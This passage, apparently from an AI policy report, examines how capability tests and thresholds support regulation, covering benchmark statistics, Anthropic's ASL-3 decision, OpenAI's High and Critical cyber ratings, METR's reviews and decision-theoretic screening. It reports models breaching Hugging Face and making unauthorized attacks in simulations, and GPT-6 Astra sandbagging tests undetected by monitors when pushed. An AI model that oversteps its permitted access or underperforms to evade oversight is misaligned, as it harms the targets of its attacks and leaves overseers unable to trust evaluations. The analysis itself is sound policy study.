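The proposal is practical, since the researchers who made it have already collected 10.7 million such responses from 444 models. Publishing the questions makes contamination more likely, and publishing test questions about weapons would itself be dangerous. A regulator could avoid both problems by receiving the records in confidence.

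### What a failed test shows

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can do that, provided they have ruled out leaked answers and scoring errors. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. A weak effort by the testers lowers the score, and the model's true ability may be far above it.

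Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools and further training. Even small differences in elicitation can change test results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier testing project. HELM had shown models worked examples of the answers it wanted, while Desai and colleagues mostly gave only instructions. On four benchmarks, the three models that both projects had tested came out in a different order, probably because the scoring program rejected answers in an unexpected format. The comparison is limited, because it covers only three models and because HELM tested base versions of the Llama 2 models while Desai and colleagues tested versions with further training. But the two projects' rankings mostly agreed on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the format of an answer matters less.

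Developers work hard to score well on mathematics benchmarks because a high score is good advertising. They have less reason to try hard on a test of weapons knowledge, where a high score could bring legal duties or delay a release. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers could even program a model to underperform on purpose, a practice known as sandbagging. A regulator given a reassuring result should therefore ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether the testers had removed its training to refuse. Models also increasingly treat prompts as possible tests, so their behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

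Even a thorough effort leaves statistical uncertainty. Suppose testers give a model 50 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

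A model that fails a task in all 50 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 6 percent. Testers can approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. They would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

Someone who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. At 6 percent, they would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. This assumes that they can recognize a success and that failures have only minor consequences.

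The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the testers tried ten tasks five times each, a model that failed a task once would probably fail it again. If repeats always gave the same result, the 50 attempts would be no more informative than ten, and the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent. However many attempts there are, the result applies only to tasks like those in the test, with the same level of elicitation.

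### Best and consistent performance

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a regulator must decide whether to measure its best performance or its typical one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two can be. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as one asking how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave each of 18 models several attempts.

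The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when they needed only one success within a family of prompt variants. They averaged about 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 8 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80 for the least.

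The choice of measure also affects whether the test shows differences between models. The top five models are tied on the most lenient measure, which makes the benchmark look saturated, but their scores range from about 80 to 92 percent on the strictest.

The researchers built each family around a prompt that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception prompts accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with those prompts than with text prompts, so more elicitation doesn't raise all scores equally.

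The measure a regulator should use depends on the legal question. For misuse, a model's best performance usually matters more than its average, since an attacker can discard the failures, so a benchmark that reports only the average score on a single try would understate the danger. Consistency matters more when the regulator is assessing safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is about 5 percent. If a law refers only to a model's "performance", the developer can report whichever measure looks better.

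### What imperfect tests are good enough for

Defenders of testing can reply that a regulator rarely needs a precise measurement, because imperfect tests can still put models in roughly the right order and reveal a large jump in ability. The critics mostly accept this. Ulurmak and Kurban call benchmark scores useful evidence, and Caban says that evaluating AI agents isn't worthless.

The study by Desai and colleagues supports the reply for general ability. Its capability benchmarks ranked models consistently, even across different subjects. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests agreed with each other about as well as tests of the same kind did. This makes it harder to measure reasoning separately, but it also means that the exact choice of test matters less to a regulator who wants to know which models are the most capable overall. The findings also held when the researchers analyzed older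 and newer models separately.

Many of the problems described above also matter less when the difference between scores is large. On a test of 100 exercises, a 40-point gap is far outside the margin of error, whereas a 4-point gap is well within it. Some contamination or a few badly written questions would be unlikely to explain a gap that large, although a regulator would still want to rule out a change in how the testers ran the model.

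Benchmark evidence fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities better than it fits most other legal standards, because the definition is relative. The AI Office has to show that a model is about as capable as the leading ones, and a developer rebutting the presumption has to show that its model is clearly behind. Rankings on several unsaturated tests can support either claim, unless the model is close to the leaders. They can also help a regulator choose which models to examine, or justify a rule requiring further tests after a sudden jump in scores.

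Rankings are much weaker evidence for an absolute claim, such as that a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. A ranking doesn't show whether the top model can do this, or whether the tenth can too. A law that depends on such a claim needs tests of the specific ability, and a model's failure on those tests is poor grounds for declaring it safe. General rankings are also a poor guide to specialized models, which may have one dangerous ability and otherwise unremarkable scores.

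Even relative claims require testing the models under similar conditions. A developer that wants to rebut the EU's presumption benefits from a low score. It could give its own model few attempts and no tools, then compare the result with the scores that rivals advertise after weeks of effort. The AI Office could prevent this by running the same tests on all the models itself, or by requiring the developer to show that it tried as hard to get a high score from its model as its rivals did with theirs.

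## Rules that depend on a finding of dangerous capability

A capability threshold takes effect when somebody concludes that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, whatever its training compute. It has four parts: a described ability, a test, a judgement about the results, and a promised response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that writes software, explains how the company applies its "High" threshold for cybersecurity:

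1. The threshold describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
2. Testers run the model on three sets of hacking exercises, each with its own pass mark.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the scores and other evidence with OpenAI's leaders.
4. If they decide to treat the model as High, OpenAI adds safeguards against misuse.

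Companies write most of these thresholds themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). They also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

SB 53 gives such promises legal force in California by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice also commit to a written framework. Neither system makes legislators define a dangerous capability, so whether a company broke the law can depend on how its own wording is interpreted.

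### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold for these protections concerned a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the protections.

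Anthropic made the decision itself, without finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its policy requires stronger protections if a model has reached a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test also leads to stronger protections.

The announcement is less clear about whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic describes the decision as proactive, which its policy allows, but the rule above made the protections compulsory while the question was open. The company also said that it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had "not surpassed" the threshold, a condition that is easier to meet than being sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could then remove the protections from a model just under the threshold, even though the rule would require them.

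The protections included classifiers, which are programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Anthropic aimed them at long, step-by-step help with weapons rather than single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, because a thief would have to move the weights out as a very large file. If Opus 4 was harmless, the protections inconvenienced users fairly little, mainly when the classifiers occasionally blocked a legitimate question.

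It remained unclear whether Opus 4 could have given serious help with a weapon. A cautious rating also protects people only if the safeguards work. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026).

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule that out because the model had passed all three sets of exercises. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the exercises are easier than real attacks. Its practice networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and less of the clutter that makes a real network hard to search.

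Some scores had barely changed since GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had decided wasn't consistent enough to be High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about 3 attempts out of 102, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if every attempt was independent. The two models also did equally well on the hardest set of hacking puzzles. Either the pass mark for consistency fell between 87 and 90 percent, or OpenAI classified the models differently because of the third test and other evidence.

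OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for High models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accepted the rating but alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

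OpenAI had added other safeguards, training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. It said the framework required the missing safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the document it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the same documents, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

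Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and on its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI handled doubt about cyber ability and autonomy in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards for High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that level out. It couldn't measure autonomy properly either, but it left out safeguards there because it had no positive evidence of the ability. It may well have been right about the model. But a company that can choose how to resolve each doubt has a lot of control over its own duties.

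California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, including the capability thresholds in them, but this duty applies only to frontier models, which the law defines using a training compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't published this model's training compute, so a prosecutor might also have had to prove that the law covered the model.

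### The argument over "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has one level above High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems";
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

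The framework says that OpenAI will then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had breached Hugging Face, several safety experts argued that the models had met this definition. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered them because they had worked on their own for a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. The phrase might require a model to find the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

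Other words in the definition are just as hard to apply. Hugging Face is one company, so breaching it doesn't prove that a model could break into "many" systems. The second condition fits the breach better, but somebody would have to decide whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and whether the attack was new.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On August 7, it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that wasn't involved in the breach. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the definition of Critical and was the first model it had placed at that level. The unreleased model from the breach had therefore never been rated Critical, and OpenAI didn't explain in either announcement why the breach didn't meet the definition.

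OpenAI gave much more evidence about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is good evidence that Astra could find serious flaws in well-protected software, but it was still up to OpenAI to decide how many systems count as "many".

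An outside test also found a large improvement, though it didn't settle the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared the share of challenges that the two models solved:

| Challenge level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. With that caveat, someone who thinks Critical should mean the skill of the very best human hackers could point to the last row.

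It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach, and in August it paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The promise allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done so.

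It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient, partly because Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking test with tempting shortcuts, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite result in its own simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them, so the result doesn't show that the released version would do the same. But it weakens OpenAI's claim that the model itself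 had become better behaved. The institute tested Astra before the release but published its findings more than three weeks after the release.

### Outside evidence from a cyber range

The AI Security Institute's later work supports OpenAI's rating of Astra's abilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practicing hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

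The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) emphasizes that the conditions differed from those of a real attack.

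| Test condition | Bearing on a Critical rating |
|---|---|
| The testers planted no route into the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design | Brings the network closer to a "hardened target" |
| The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Suits a rating of ability, but doesn't measure the risk from the public version |
| No security team was watching | Real defenders might have noticed an attack that lasted 15 hours |
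| A setup error gave the models a head start | Makes the result somewhat less impressive |
| All the attempts were on one network | Doesn't show that the models could break into "many" systems |

If the 12 attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. That conclusion is reasonable, especially for the second half of the definition, although a network with nobody defending it does not fully represent a hardened target.

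The result is less helpful on the July dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are consistent with its High rating, but the model was also one of two that breached Hugging Face, a real company. The institute hasn't reported any test of the other, unreleased model. Outside evidence can also come late. The institute published this result on December 1, three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

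METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined a developer's written argument instead of testing the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then addresses how likely they are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic would stop the harm. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

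In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

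A low rating that rests mainly on limited capability has to be argued again for every stronger model. The evidence for limited capability may also become harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. The experiment was adversarial, and OpenAI didn't find that Astra does this unprompted. The experiment also wasn't on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

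The October review was "relatively lightweight". METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had more access for a second review, which covered the section on models that automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

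Anthropic had less evidence for assessing this threshold than it once had, because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. It had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its February report. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on that subject.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't act as a regulator would. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's reviews are some evidence against this argument, since METR criticized Anthropic in public even though Anthropic could veto the reviews. But when a company has a veto, the published reviews may be more favorable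 than the rest.

Nobody has to act on METR's October finding. Anthropic's rating stood, and a regulator couldn't treat weak evidence for a low rating as proof of a high one.

### Faults the disputes have in common

Vague wording becomes more useful to a company once its framework has legal force. An outsider can show that a developer broke a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific test score, but a developer that promised only suitable measures for advanced abilities can nearly always argue that it complied. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely. Johnston called the law's demands a low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed.

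In every case, the developer was also the first to rate its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards for abilities they couldn't prove their models had, so self-rating didn't always lead to low ratings. But the high ratings delayed releases by weeks at most. Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out at the same time as their ratings, and Astra came out two days after OpenAI confirmed that it was Critical. A company would find it much harder to rate its own model fairly if a high rating meant losing a year of sales.

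Developers' rules for inconclusive tests are incomplete. Anthropic's policy has such a rule, but it relies on the phrase "sufficiently far", which isn't a measurable distance. In February, OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out a High rating. In August, it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. A law could specify what a developer must do while tests are inconclusive, and who decides when the results are conclusive.

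### The case for capability thresholds

Despite these faults, defenders of capability thresholds can still prefer them to compute thresholds because they are based on the dangers people fear. OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous without needing to compare its training compute with any legal limit. The same definition of dangerous capability could cover a small distilled model or an agent built from several models, both of which can fall outside a compute threshold. The response can also be specific to the danger, as Anthropic's narrow classifiers for weapons were.

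Capability thresholds also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came close to the top level, and could still use that level in September 2026. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given ability fell almost ninefold, even by the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress described earlier. The tests do become too easy, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench illustrates, but OpenAI could replace that test without changing the definition of the level.

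The meaning of some definitions changes over time in less obvious ways. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks, so once one model has removed them, a later model with the same ability arguably has no existing bottlenecks to remove. What counts as "hardened" in the Critical definition depends on how good defenses are at the time. Anthropic avoided this problem in its ASL-3 protections by comparing a model's help with a fixed baseline, what people could do without any language models.

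Raman and colleagues point out that capability is still only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who uses a model and what obstacles they face. Some researchers would rather define thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm, but estimates of rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They also warn that thresholds for spectacular abilities can draw attention away from small specialized tools and from harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination.

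## Setting a line when the measurements are poor

A regulator often has to decide whether to regulate a model without knowing if it is dangerous. Raman and colleagues advise adding a margin of safety, but that leaves open how wide the margin should be. The regulator can use decision theory to work this out from the harm of regulating a safe model and the harm of leaving a dangerous one unregulated.

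### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, which here means burdening a safe model, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, which means missing a dangerous one. If the regulator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because acting is a mistake only if the model is safe. If the regulator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

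p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the line falls at a 1/21 chance that a model is dangerous, or about 4.8 percent. The regulator should then act even on a model that is 95 percent likely to be safe. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, regulating 100 such models would burden 95 safe ones and do 95 units of harm, while regulating none would miss five dangerous ones and do 100.

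The formula is the same in any field, but a false alarm can be worse than a miss. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, mainly reports results for the case where a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, which puts the line at 67 percent.

### How the duty moves the line

Both costs depend on what the law requires of the developer. A ban costs the developer of a safe model far more than a reporting requirement does. A ban also prevents more harm if the model is dangerous, since a developer who only has to file a report can still release the model. C_FN should therefore include only the harm that the requirement would have prevented.

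The figures in this table are invented. They assume that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm on average.

| Duty | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Impose the duty above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | $0.5 million | $50 million | 1.0% |
| Undergo outside testing | $5 million | $200 million | 2.4% |
| Delay release by six months | $100 million | $500 million | 17% |
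| Ban | $500 million | $900 million | 36% |

A model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous should be reported and tested, but not delayed or banned. If the harm were ten times greater, the line for a ban would fall to about 5 percent.

Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They recommend that cruder proxies trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and less final, and that stricter duties have a higher threshold, other things being equal. US policymakers haven't followed this advice, because they have used the same threshold of 10^26 operations for both light and strict duties. The 2023 executive order required reports to the government above that threshold, and Illinois now requires yearly outside audits above it for developers that also meet a revenue threshold, which doesn't track danger.

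### A screening example

A test result changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, and therefore which duties make sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 models are above a compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
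| Flagged by the test | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Cleared by the test | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Most of the flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. Even a small error rate among the safe models produces more false alarms than there are dangerous models. The chance of being dangerous is about 30 percent for a flagged model (8 in 27) and 1.2 percent for a cleared one (2 in 173).

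Given the costs in the earlier table, the regulator should delay the flagged models but not ban them. The cleared models should still have to publish reports, because 1.2 percent is just above the line for that duty. A law that dropped every duty once a model passed its test would end reporting too early.

The test is valuable despite its false alarms. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, regulating all 200 models does 190 units of harm and regulating none does 200. Regulating only the flagged models does 59, of which 19 come from false alarms and 40 from the two misses.

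A regulator also needs enough staff to investigate the models its test flags. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a study of rules against money laundering, notes that thresholds in that field are partly meant to keep the number of alerts within what investigators can handle. An AI agency that could examine only 15 models a year would have to set its test to flag fewer models, and would then miss more than two dangerous ones.

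### A cheap filter and a closer look

The example already has two stages, because only models above the compute threshold took the test. A third stage would reduce the false alarms. Suppose experts spend several weeks examining each of the 27 flagged models, catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. On average, they would flag about seven dangerous models and one safe one. A model that failed both the test and the examination would have an 88 percent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify a ban.

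The saving comes from using the expensive method on 27 models instead of 200. Regulators in other fields work this way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

Each extra stage also lets some dangerous models through. The test missed two, and the experts would wrongly clear about one more. The calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the test's. If the experts relied on the same flawed exercises, they would mostly repeat the test's errors, and the 88 percent figure would be too high.

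Later stages can't catch a dangerous model that the first filter excluded. Suppose there are another 800 models below the compute threshold, and four of them are dangerous. Even a perfect test of the models above the threshold would find only 10 of the 14 dangerous models. Giving the ordinary test to the other 800 would catch about three more but add 80 false alarms. Each of those 800 models has only a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, which is below every line in the table of duties, so the regulator would be right to leave any one of them alone, even though leaving them all alone means four dangerous models go unexamined.

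Spot checks wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. If the regulator tested 50 of the 800 models at random, the sample would have a 77 percent chance of containing none of the four. To find them, the regulator would need another source of information, such as incident reports or whistleblowers.

### How much testing a clean result needs

How much testing a regulator should demand before clearing a model also depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this amount for tests in which a model answers a series of prompts and never gives a harmful answer. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By the formula above, the regulator should clear the model only once the probability that it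 is unsafe has fallen from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

The number of harmless answers this takes depends on how rare the harm is:

| Rate of harmful answers from an unsafe model | Harmless answers needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

These figures assume that prompts are independent and that a safe model gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to clear a model of common harms but not of rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

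Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer attempts. If an expert team's attack would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones, three separate failed attacks would be enough to clear a model. These rates are hypothetical. To measure the first, testers would have to try the attack on a model they already knew to be unsafe, and developers rarely publish such results.

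### Where the calculation fails

The least reliable number in the screening example is the 10 dangerous models, because nobody knows the real number. If only one of the 200 were dangerous, a flagged model would have about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 30 percent, and the case for delaying it would disappear. The regulator couldn't easily tell the two situations apart by counting flagged models, because the test would flag about 21 if one model were dangerous and 27 if ten were, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

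Regulators also have to guess how much harm each mistake does. The study of money laundering notes that they can rarely observe this harm, and it uses values chosen only to reflect a plausible imbalance between the two mistakes. For AI, the harm from a miss would include disasters that have never happened.

Legislators can still use the formula to see which disagreements matter. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a model is dangerous range from 3 to 30 percent. If the costs are those in the table of duties, then reporting and outside testing are worthwhile even at 3 percent, and a ban isn't worthwhile even at 30. The experts' disagreement matters only if legislators are considering a delay.

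A harder problem is that developers respond to the rule. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines how developers could avoid a compute threshold. Developers who expect their model to be dangerous have the most to gain from avoiding it, so the models just below a threshold could be riskier than their compute suggests.

The test's error rates can change for the same reason. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which saturation and contamination make a benchmark less accurate over time. Suppose the test in the screening example began to catch only half of the dangerous models while still flagging 10 percent of the safe ones. The total loss from the two kinds of mistake would roughly double, from 59 units to 119. A regulator who still believed the test caught 80 percent of dangerous models wouldn't notice, because a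 missed model looks the same as a safe one until it causes harm.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the test questions secret and replacing them continually, while publishing the procedures. This would slow the decline, but they expect new questions to become more and more expensive, because only a few experts can write ones hard enough for the best models.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator with poor measurements could also wait for better ones. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem with waiting. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

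Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in gasoline. By the time those harms were obvious, cities and industries depended on cars as they were.

Collingridge would have rejected the calculation in this section, at least for a new technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge thought decision-makers at that stage faced ignorance, not risk, and had no meaningful probabilities to put into a formula. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and that it does little damage in the meantime. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology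 becomes. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the forecasts that Collingridge considered impossible. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that, for most technologies, people know something before it is too late to act, so they can make partial predictions and improve them.

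AI in 2026 fits that description. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster involving an AI-designed pathogen, but regulators already know that models can find new software flaws and break into companies. Even so, AI is likely to be one of the harder cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the issues that have proved hardest to manage.

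### How much evidence to demand

People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" worry mainly about acting on speculation. Governor Newsom took this position when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing technology. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same help, restricting a model imposes a burden and prevents little harm.

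A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made a more limited demand in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which could still allow milder policies on weaker evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these positions and reply that a high standard of evidence favors inaction. They argue that the existing evidence is biased in several ways:

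- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
- Researchers study what they can measure easily, and many effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.
- A good record can hide a growing danger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.
- Much of the research is done or paid for by the companies that regulation would affect.

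They also compare the calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaigns to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI businesses that their article didn't list. These ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

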